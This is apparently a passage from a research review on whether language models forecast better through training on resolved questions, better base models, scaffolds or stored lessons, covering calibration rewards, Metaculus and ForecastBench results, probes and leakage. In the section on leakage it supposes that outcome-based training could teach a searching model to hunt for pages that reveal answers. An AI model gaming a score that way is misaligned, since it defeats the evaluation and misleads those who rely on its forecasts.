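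Training therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market. Some of that improvement may not be due to practice, because 0.190 is the score for the average of seven forecasts per question, and averaging usually improves accuracy without training. When trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions, the best method reached 0.199.

The researchers also simulated betting one share on every question against the market price. The trained model made $52, a return of over 10%, even though the market was more accurate overall. This suggests its forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. But o1 made $39 without this training, so most of that information was available to a good general model.

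In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) argues that single outcomes are too noisy to be good training targets. To test this, Levy turned school arithmetic problems into artificial forecasting questions. If the answer to a problem was 60, the program drew yes or no, with a 60% chance of yes, and scored the model's answer against that draw. The results were closer to those of a model trained on the true answers in one run, and closer to those of a model that had learned only how to format its answers in the other.

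Levy therefore trained on the current market prices of 512 popular Polymarket questions instead of their outcomes. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters came to agree with the market more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Training on prices avoids the noise in outcomes, but it is closer to being taught by a better forecaster than to practicing. Agreement with the market also can't show whether the model could ever beat it. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes much larger improvements after switching from prices to real outcomes. By then the model also had a better research environment, so the switch may not have been the cause.

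### Rewards for open-ended answers

Yes-or-no questions are especially noisy because a model that reasons badly still favors the correct answer about half the time. Chandak and colleagues mostly used open-ended questions instead, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A lucky guess is unlikely on such questions, so a correct answer is better evidence of good reasoning. One language model wrote the questions from about 250,000 news articles, and another checked them. The team trained OpenForecaster from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each question, OpenForecaster gives one answer and a probability that the answer is right.

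Training a model like this requires a reward that covers both the answer and the probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, under the name reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and its stated confidence.

If an answer has a chance c of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of c, which earns it c². It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that chance honestly. Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, lack this property. Under the logarithmic score, a model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows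 is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on factual and mathematical questions, which already have answers, rather than on forecasts. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, a model trained only to be correct got 63.0% right, but its stated confidence was off by an average of 0.37. A model trained with RLCR got 62.1% right, and its confidence was off by an average of 0.03. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced this average error from 0.26 to 0.10.

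This reward does little to encourage better guesses on hard forecasting questions. Under the c² formula, raising a guess's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the average reward. When Chandak and colleagues used this reward, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They then added another point for a correct answer, which raises the benefit of the better guess to 0.0575 without changing the best confidence to state. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved while the probability score stayed equally good. Rewarding accuracy alone did much worse, producing a negative probability score that was lower than a model would get by always stating zero confidence.

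The quality of the questions mattered just as much. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks still contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed improved the model, and training on 10,000 that had passed every check improved it more.

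The final test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, based on news from five outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. OpenForecaster had a better probability score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, but several larger models named the right answer more often.

Some of this improvement may come from newer facts learned in training. The original Qwen3 usually treated events in 2024 as future events, and the training questions covered January 2024 to April 2025. All the models in the test received the same recent articles, which should reduce this advantage but not remove it. OpenForecaster outperformed the untrained model in each of the four test months. A lead that came only from newer facts should shrink as those facts go out of date, but four months with fewer than 100 questions each is too little data to show whether it did.

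### Finding evidence and using it

In most of these experiments, a program collected the news before training started. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this gives the models no practice in searching for information. In the human tournaments, the most accurate forecasters followed the news more closely than the others did.

The quality of the evidence a model is given seems to affect how much it gains from training, even when it doesn't learn to search. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, then tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. On the scale used, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. With Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8,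 slightly above the best general models it was compared with. Without them, it gained only 3 points.

The training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period and several months after it, so the model could have learned facts that gave it an unfair advantage. Better use of the research is a more plausible explanation for most of the gain, because such facts should have helped at least as much when the model had no research to read, and the version without research gained less than half as much.

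Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, a system that does its own searching, starting from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025. They used 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates between August 2025 and February 2026. On each date, the model searches an archive of only those articles published by then, reads some of them, runs calculations if needed, and gives a probability for every possible outcome. It forecasts each event on about four dates, making 16 attempts on each date.

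The main test used 230 events from March to May 2026, taken from Forecast-Dojo, a collection of forecasting questions with a matching news archive. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 0 to 2 scale. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, scored 0.624 with the same tools. Training also improved more than calibration, since the outcome the trained model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training.

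Training on several dates per event helped considerably. A version that trained on only one date per event, with the same 1,028 outcomes and the same number of updates, scored 0.668, so the extra dates produced about 40% of the total improvement. They helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, where the Brier score improved by 0.072, and least in the last three days, where it improved by 0.017. A model can evidently learn more from an outcome by forecasting it from several different sets of evidence.

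A forecast can fall short of the best possible one because the forecaster missed useful evidence or misjudged the evidence they had. Ye and colleagues call these shortfalls the information gap and the reporting gap, and show that under a proper scoring rule they add up exactly to the total shortfall. Suppose the articles a model has read support a probability of 0.7, and one more article, which it hasn't found, is equally likely to raise that to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. Missing the article adds 0.04 (the square of 0.2) on average to the model's Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. If the model then forecasts 0.8 instead of 0.7, that adds another 0.01.

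To see which gap training had reduced, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before training and those it found afterward. They gave each set to four models that could not search, which they call readers, and asked for forecasts. If the same reader forecasts better with the second set, AlphaBet has found better evidence. If AlphaBet forecasts better than the untrained model with the same articles, it has become better at using evidence. The table shows the Brier scores.

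| Reader | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The articles AlphaBet found improved every reader's score by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of the readers had no part in the training, so AlphaBet had learned to find articles that were more useful in general, not just better suited to its own reasoning. Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet improved the score by about 0.06, whichever articles they read. Roughly four-fifths of the combined improvement therefore came from using the articles better.

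AlphaBet also beat the untrained model by 0.035 when neither had any articles. It may have learned to be less confident when it has little information, or it may have absorbed facts from the training events. Those events ended just before the test period, so the facts could have helped, but 1,028 outcomes contain little news. AlphaBet's lead also grew when both models had recent articles, so absorbed facts probably don't explain most of it.

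More training may do little for a model that already makes good use of its evidence. Singh (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that a trained model, a leading general model and a conventional statistical method all reached the same Brier score. The market scored slightly better, which Singh attributes to live in-game information that none of the three had.

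### What carries over to other questions

AlphaBet's gains extended to FutureX, a separate benchmark. On 343 of its questions, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528 and accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. The gains therefore weren't specific to Polymarket questions. But the FutureX questions covered the same three months as the main test, and the model searched the same news archive, so we can't conclude that the gains would last for years or extend to other kinds of forecasting.

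The format of the practice questions limits which forecasts improve. Chandak and colleagues trained the same model on either 20,000 open-ended questions or 20,000 yes-or-no questions, then tested it on open-ended ones. Practice on open-ended questions raised the probability score from −0.009 to 0.086, while practice on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Practice on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on a mixture improved forecasts in both formats, so the final OpenForecaster training included 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

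Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated OpenForecaster's method on GLM-4.5-Air, using questions written from their own news archive. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo. The model had practised on articles chosen in advance, and when it had to search for itself, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenForecaster, which gives a probability for only one answer. Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes, which is a crude assumption when events have about eight possible outcomes on average.

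Calibration seems to carry over more easily. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on three general tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, although it was trained only on forecasting. Damani and colleagues found the same for RLCR. Training on one set of factual questions reduced their model's average gap between confidence and accuracy on six other sets from 0.40 to 0.21, while training for correctness alone increased it to 0.46. RLCR raised accuracy on the six sets only from 53.3% to 56.2%.

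Better calibration did not make OpenForecaster's forecasts fully coherent. Chandak and colleagues checked whether its probabilities for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. In their detailed results, inconsistency fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, much less than the 44% and 19% they give in the main text. For forecasts of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, inconsistency rose by 46% and 37% on the two measures.

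## The view that better base models explain most of the gains

After training on 1,028 past events, AlphaBet forecast about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model using the same tools. People who credit base models with most of the recent progress would expect this. They argue that each new generation of models has more knowledge and is better at reasoning and searching, so its forecasts improve along with its other abilities. They think practice on resolved questions adds less, mainly better calibration and correctly formatted answers.

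In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By the time he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close. He gives general progress as his reason for changing his mind, since models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics and could do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer.

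### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run contests between AI bots and human professionals since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. Each bot is a program that passes questions to one or more language models and submits forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals with strong records on the site answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also chose a team of ten bots by their scores on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99.

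For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 65% when the professionals gave it 80%. An average of −1.25 means the bots typically gave it 79% when the professionals gave it 80%. The first five scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the sixth comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

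| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons could easily be chance. Individually, though, nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

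The timing doesn't fit the base-model view very well. Models improved a lot between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, but the bot team's score didn't. Metaculus points out that the intervals are wide enough for the true score to have been about −15 in all four quarters. The professionals may also have improved, since they can use language models too.

Metaculus found that in late 2024 the best bot and the professionals were both well calibrated, and that the professionals led because they were better at discriminating between events that happened and events that didn't. Training that improved only calibration could not have closed that gap.

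### Better models or better programs around them

Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give a cleaner measure of the models. In spring 2026 it ran 65 of them with the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each generally searched for news, made five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. The prompt has changed little since 2024, so most of the differences between these bots come from the models.

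The bot that used GPT-4o came 4th in the first contest, 17th in the second and 44th (second to last) in the third. GPT-4o hadn't changed, so the bot fell mainly because its competitors got better. Wilson and Bash concluded that the base model matters most and that extra prompting and infrastructure bring marginal gains.

Some of the competitors' advantage may have come from more recent knowledge. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses and other research, cites a backtest in which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models news articles made up for only part of the decline.

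More reasoning also helps, without any practice. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one, on a scale where 0 is the average for the competing bots. If effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all eight models doing better at the higher setting would be 1 in 256, but the comparisons weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

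The best bots now use a scaffold, a program around the model that may split a question into parts, run several searches and combine many forecasts. In the autumn 2025 contest, the top five bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without scaffolds. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that frontier models improve by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a good scaffold adds about as much as nine months of model progress. The best of Metaculus's single-prompt bots fell from 1st place in early 2025 to 18th in spring 2026.

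At 0.9 points a month, better models would explain about 8 of the nearly 19 points that the bot team gained in the roughly nine months between the contests of the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Better scaffolds and luck would have to explain the rest. This rough estimate probably understates the effect of better models, because newer models also make better use of scaffolds, as Metaculus observes. The same scaffold may help GPT-5.4 much more than it helped GPT-4o.

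Developers can also use resolved questions to improve a scaffold. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's bot was first of 163 in the summer contest at the time of writing, and that most of the work behind it used questions that had already resolved. The developers could see which version of the scaffold scored better and keep it. This is practice in a sense, but it changes only the scaffold, not the model.

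It isn't clear how much this kind of testing usually helps. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of the makers of 48 spring bots, found a correlation of only 0.11 between testing on resolved questions and a bot's score. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation of any feature, at 0.42, but even that wasn't significant after adjusting for the 33 features tested. Among the leading models, a later release date correlated with the score at only 0.14. The survey therefore supports the base-model view only weakly, and it doesn't show that the newest model always forecasts best.

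### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses dataset questions, which come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi AI's system led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

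"Indistinguishable" means that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, and the values for the other two companies' entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. Those results are also consistent with a modest lead for the superforecasters. Earlier trends had pointed to about the same date. In October 2025 the institute's data showed models improving by 0.016 Brier points a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026.

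The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, because the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are essential to their normal method. The objection seems right, given how much updating mattered in the tournaments. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

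Market questions raise another problem, because ForecastBench can show models the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market prices and found that 442 did worse than they would have by repeating those prices. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

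*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published analysis of 25 rounds of ForecastBench, reports that the information models add to the market price did not increase over two years of scaling. If that is correct, some of the models' apparent progress on market questions comes from making better use of a price that other people set. Score gains of that kind are poor evidence of forecasting skill, however the model was trained.

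Removing the price from the question wouldn't completely solve this, because a bot that can search may still find the price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation of one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

The models did better on dataset questions, which offer less to copy. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only these questions. Much of the work is finding long data series and calculating base rates, so we expect general improvements in search and data analysis to help. The institute warns that language models may have an advantage on such questions that doesn't extend to one-off events.

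### How many leading systems trained on resolved questions

Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI superforecaster is usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a scaffold. The developers mostly describe their own systems this way. The description of xAI's entry comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which predates the July announcement, so xAI may have changed its method since.

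| System | Result | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | First on ForecastBench, July 2026 | Searches in several stages, then combines forecasts from several models |
| xAI | Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench | An early Grok 4.20 with its standard tools, averaging eight forecasts |
| Torchcast | Top three places on the preliminary leaderboard | Several agents, using both its own trained models and commercial ones |
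| GreeneiBot2 | Won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest | Several search services and general models, combining several runs |
| Mantic | Fourth in the same contest | Has trained a model on resolved questions, but may not use it in contests |

Of these five, only Mantic has clearly trained a model on resolved questions. Torchcast may have done so, but its description doesn't cover what its models trained on. The institute gives no description of Google DeepMind's system. Training was also rare among the early Metaculus bots. In late 2024, only one of the 13 surveyed bots with above-average scores had any extra training, and it didn't win.

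Lightning Rod is the main exception. It trained an earlier model, Foresight-32B, on resolved questions. Its *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that a newer small model, Foresight-v3, has reached the superforecasters' range on ForecastBench. The company is describing its own product, but the questions were live. If Foresight-v3 was trained similarly to Foresight-32B, this is the best sign so far that a small trained model can compete with much larger general ones.

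The distinction between general and trained models may also be less clear than it looks in the table. AI companies rarely publish everything they train their models on. If a company includes resolved forecasting questions in its next model's general training, outsiders will count the resulting improvement as base-model progress.

### One base model before and after training

Contests compare whole systems, so they can't show what training would add to a particular model. The experiments with AlphaBet, OpenForecaster and Mantic's gpt-oss-120b are better for measuring this because they hold the base model fixed. Training improved all three, so better base models can't explain all of the gains.

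A trained model stops improving once its training ends, while general models keep getting better. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that training on outcomes has raised small open models towards the level of the previous generation of commercial models, but that none matched the best models of its time. It treats Mantic's much larger model separately and says that it matched Gemini 3 Pro.

In one comparison from AlphaBet's results, GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer general model, forecast slightly better than AlphaBet when both had the same articles, even though training had improved AlphaBet's use of articles most.

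The obvious next step is to give the same training to a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Terra. It might gain less, because it has fewer mistakes to correct. Mantic's experiment gives some reason for optimism, since gpt-oss-120b is fairly large and gained more from training when it had better research. Mantic's best combination of four models also included the trained one, alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. A model can improve an average without being the best member, as long as its errors differ from the others'. The trained model may therefore have learned something from outcomes that the general models lack.

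### How much comes from reporting alone

Some of the benefit of training is available much more cheaply. Platt scaling takes a finished forecast p and replaces it with a new one, p′, using two numbers, a and b, that someone has fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

If a is 0 and b is 0.7, a forecast of 90% becomes 82% and one of 10% becomes 18%. If b is 1.3, the 90% becomes 95%. As long as b is positive, the formula never changes which of two events has the higher probability, and it adds no new information.

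On two quarters of Metaculus contests, this adjustment improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Turtel and colleagues' reinforcement learning improved a model's score by 0.025. The questions and models were different, so we can't conclude that calibration accounted for two-thirds of the gain from training. Still, experiments on forecasting training should compare the trained model with the base model after rescaling the base model's forecasts, because a trained model that doesn't score better has probably not learned much about the world.

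A more direct test is to look inside the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis had trained for forecasting from Qwen3-8B, also OpenForecaster's base model. As a language model works through a question, each layer of its network produces lists of numbers called activations. Without changing the model, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right.

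They compared the probe's estimates with the confidence the model stated in its answers. They also ran the test on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Calibration error in this table is an average gap, not a squared one. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, probe |
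|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

In the general models, the activations indicated which answers were right better than the stated confidence did. When the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, this advantage in discrimination remained for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer significant for GLM-4.7-Flash.

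The trained forecaster's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. We would expect this if forecasting training mainly taught the model to report information it already represented. But the trained and general models had different base models and news summaries, so something other than training could explain the difference between them. Probing Qwen3-8B before and after forecasting training would settle the question. If a probe on the original model did as well as the trained model's stated confidence, training would have improved only the reporting.

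Eternis-Forecaster 8B was still overconfident after training. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The probe corrected much of this, but a probe also has to learn from resolved questions, and the ones for the general models used 3,945. The probe results are therefore evidence against the need to retrain the whole model, but not against the value of learning from outcomes.

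Better reporting can't supply an answer that is missing from the model's candidates. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger Eternis model answer without written reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions, its answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer given without reasoning was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates.

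Accuracy depended far more on what the model had read. The smaller Eternis model was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Questions whose answers appear in the news are probably easier anyway, so the articles don't explain the whole difference. But the gap suggests that the base model's knowledge and the quality of the search set a limit that better reporting by the model can't overcome.

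Better reporting of information that the base model already represented can't explain all of AlphaBet's improvement, because other models forecast better with the articles AlphaBet found. It may explain some of the improvement, since AlphaBet's base model was GLM-4.5-Air, one of the general models in the table. The part of the gain that came from using the articles better could include both better reasoning and better reporting.

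### Leakage and the lack of live tests

Most of the evidence for forecasting training comes from backtests, while the main evidence for better base models comes from live contests. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a backtest can leak outcomes. A model may receive later information in its inputs, for example through the faulty date filters and edited articles that Paleka and colleagues describe, or it may have learned the outcome from its training data. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the second problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes.

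Even rare leaks can reverse a close result. On resolved ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median scored 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. At that rate, if leaks were independent, a forecast that used 20 results would have a 28% chance of including at least one leak.

Many of those leaks would be harmless, but Zhang and Stadie calculate that leaks on just 3.6% of otherwise typical questions would account for AIA Forecaster's entire lead if they moved forecasts halfway to the outcome. The developers also ran a live test against market prices, but 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

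Another claim of superhuman forecasting depended on rescaling as well as a backtest. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, an AI system beat the human crowd, 0.0934 to 0.0952, only after the researchers applied Platt scaling to the system's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Before scaling, the system scored 0.0999. An informal check on a different set of questions did not reproduce the result.

Leakage is less of a problem when researchers compare a model before and after training, because both versions may have access to the same leaked articles. It remains a problem, though, because outcome-based training rewards whatever leads to a good score. A model that does its own searching could therefore learn to look for pages that reveal the answer. Even a well-dated archive like AlphaBet's can't fully rule out leakage if publishers edited articles before the archive saved them.

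Live results avoid the problem, but they rarely isolate the effect of training. Foresight-32B reached first place on a live sports leaderboard, which shows that it forecast sports well but doesn't show how much training helped. A clean test would be to enter a trained model and its base model in the same live contest, with the same scaffold and news, and rescale the base model's forecasts using earlier results. Metaculus already runs dozens of bots in nearly this way. With about 300 questions, its leading bots' scores had margins of error of roughly 3 to 4 points either way, so one season could detect a benefit as large as that of a good scaffold but might miss a smaller one.

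## Whether models learn from feedback while they forecast

A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, regardless of how its forecasts turn out. If it gives an event a 90% chance and the event doesn't happen, it will answer a similar question next week in much the same way unless its context, the text it reads before answering, includes a record of the miss. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that forecasts for months has to write notes to files and read the useful ones back later.

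Learning through notes takes much less compute than retraining. People can also read the notes, and another model can use them. But a note's usefulness depends on how well the model explains why a forecast failed, and one outcome is weak evidence of the reason, for models as for people.

### From one outcome to a later forecast

In *ForecastCompass*, Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a memory system in which an agent reviews its forecasts after questions resolve. The agent searches for news, lists the factors that matter and gives a probability, and the system saves its reasoning. After the question resolves, the agent reads evidence from after the event and writes a second analysis of what would have pointed to the actual outcome. The model then compares the two analyses, looking for factors it missed, signals it relied on too heavily, and probabilities that were too high or too low.

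The model then combines its comparisons and rewrites its notes on that type of question. When a new question arrives, the system identifies its type and adds the matching notes to the agent's prompt.

Suppose the agent expected an app to rise in the rankings because it was well known and had good reviews, but the app fell. The agent would gain little from a note that the app is popular, and more from a reminder to check the app's recent changes in rank, whether the store was promoting it, and what its competitors were doing.

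The second analysis is the riskiest step because the model already has evidence of the outcome. Like a person with hindsight bias, it can easily produce a neat explanation for what was only bad luck. To limit this, ForecastCompass keeps only lessons that recur across several questions.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, use a similar loop for airline ticket sales. Their agent adjusts a statistical forecast, for example to allow for a holiday, and later compares actual sales with the original and adjusted forecasts. The comparison shows whether the adjustment helped and by how much, which is more informative than a yes or no.

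### Three months of replayed news

FutureSim, a simulation by Goel and colleagues, gives agents about three months to learn. All 330 questions open on 24 December 2025, including one about who will be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister. Agents can give up to five answers per question, each with a probability, and revise them on any day until the question resolves. Each time an agent moves to the next day, the system adds that day's news, reveals the answers to any resolved questions, and shows the agent its scores. By the end of February, 214 of the 330 questions have resolved.

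Accuracy, the share of questions on which an agent's top answer was right, rose during the run for every model. GPT-5.5 did best, at about 25%. However, accuracy is calculated over all 330 questions from the first day, using the agent's current answer for any question still open. As in the human tournaments, news alone could therefore raise the score, and about 244,000 new articles arrived during the run.

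Goel and colleagues changed parts of the simulation to test what contributed to the improvement, but they never withheld the outcomes while leaving everything else the same, so FutureSim doesn't isolate the effect of outcome feedback.

The closest test of feedback alone was a run in which GPT-5.5 received no news after the first day. The paper describes no change to how outcomes were reported, so the model presumably still saw answers and scores as questions resolved. Its final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when it received daily news. It kept revising its forecasts and became more confident without new evidence, until its skill score fell below zero, which is worse than abstaining. If it still received scores, they didn't prevent this overconfidence.

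In another test, three models all did worse when they couldn't write notes. But agents used notes to store search results and their reasoning about open questions as well as lessons from resolved ones, so access to earlier search results could account for the whole benefit.

Goel and colleagues also started every agent from the forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. None of the agents raised the average skill score to zero, although they repeatedly received feedback that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero. The researchers conclude that agents fail to move away from bad starting points.

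The test's instructions may be partly to blame. Agents were told not to forecast a question again from scratch, and to change a forecast only if they found specific new evidence. A run of bad scores isn't new evidence about any one open question, so an agent that followed the instructions would leave most of its bad forecasts unchanged. Losses on questions that resolved early also stayed in the average, which made it harder to bring the average up to zero.

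Experience didn't make GPT-5.5 more accurate than a fresh start. When the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the question resolved, it got 31.2% right, compared with 24.8% for the agent that had followed events for three months. Both could search the same news by then. The fresh forecasts probably benefited from more attention to each question and from having no earlier answer to bias them. Their skill score was no better, though, because they spread their probabilities poorly over the possible answers.

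Notes could also do harm. Goel and colleagues saw models treat reasons and lessons they had written earlier as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. The researchers don't say how often this happened. A model can easily drop the "probably" when it summarises a tentative guess, and the model that reads the summary later can't tell how weak the evidence was.

The FutureSim researchers could test the effect of outcome feedback more directly. Their own version of the agent software stores general lessons separately from notes on individual questions, so they could give one copy of an agent both the lessons and the notes, give another copy only the notes, and compare the two on questions that resolve in March. Both copies would still learn many outcomes from news reports, but only the first would have lessons drawn from them.

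### Systems that store lessons

ForecastCompass comes closer to this comparison because Chang, Du and colleagues ran the same model with and without stored lessons. They used questions from FutureX and from Prophet Arena, a collection based on prediction markets. Each week the agent forecast new questions using only lessons from earlier ones. The table shows Brier scores (0 to 2, by the paper's formula) averaged over four weeks. The middle column shows a version that stopped learning after an initial batch of resolved questions.

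| Model and questions | No memory | Initial lessons only | Lessons revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

These gains are large for a method that doesn't change the model's weights. The initial lessons account for about half to nine-tenths of each gain. People in the calibration experiments also improved mostly after their first round of feedback.

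Results from the first of the four weeks are biased in the system's favor because the researchers used that week to choose how many times the model should revise its notes. On Prophet Arena that week, GPT-5-mini scored 0.130 without memory, 0.135 with notes it had revised once, and 0.064 with notes it had revised three times, so they chose three revisions. In the other three weeks, with that setting fixed, memory still improved its score by 0.079 on Prophet Arena and 0.042 on FutureX.

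The averages also give every week the same weight, however many questions it had. When the researchers counted each question equally, the gain on Prophet Arena was still 0.076, but the gain on FutureX was only 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.044. The FutureX gain is probably real but could be very small.

The researchers also let GPT-5-mini answer without memory but with evidence from after each question resolved. It scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena, worse than the 0.075 it scored with stored lessons and no later evidence. They suggest that hindsight made it overconfident. Its searches may also have often failed to find the answer. Even so, the result is hard to explain, because we would expect evidence of what happened to help at least as much as general advice. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

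It is also unclear how much the lessons depend on the outcomes. A model could probably have written sensible advice about app rankings without seeing any outcomes, and giving a forecaster such advice is closer to instruction than to practice. Turtel and colleagues addressed a similar problem in training by including comparison models that learned from random rankings. Chang, Du and colleagues report no equivalent comparison with notes that the model wrote without seeing outcomes or after seeing false ones.

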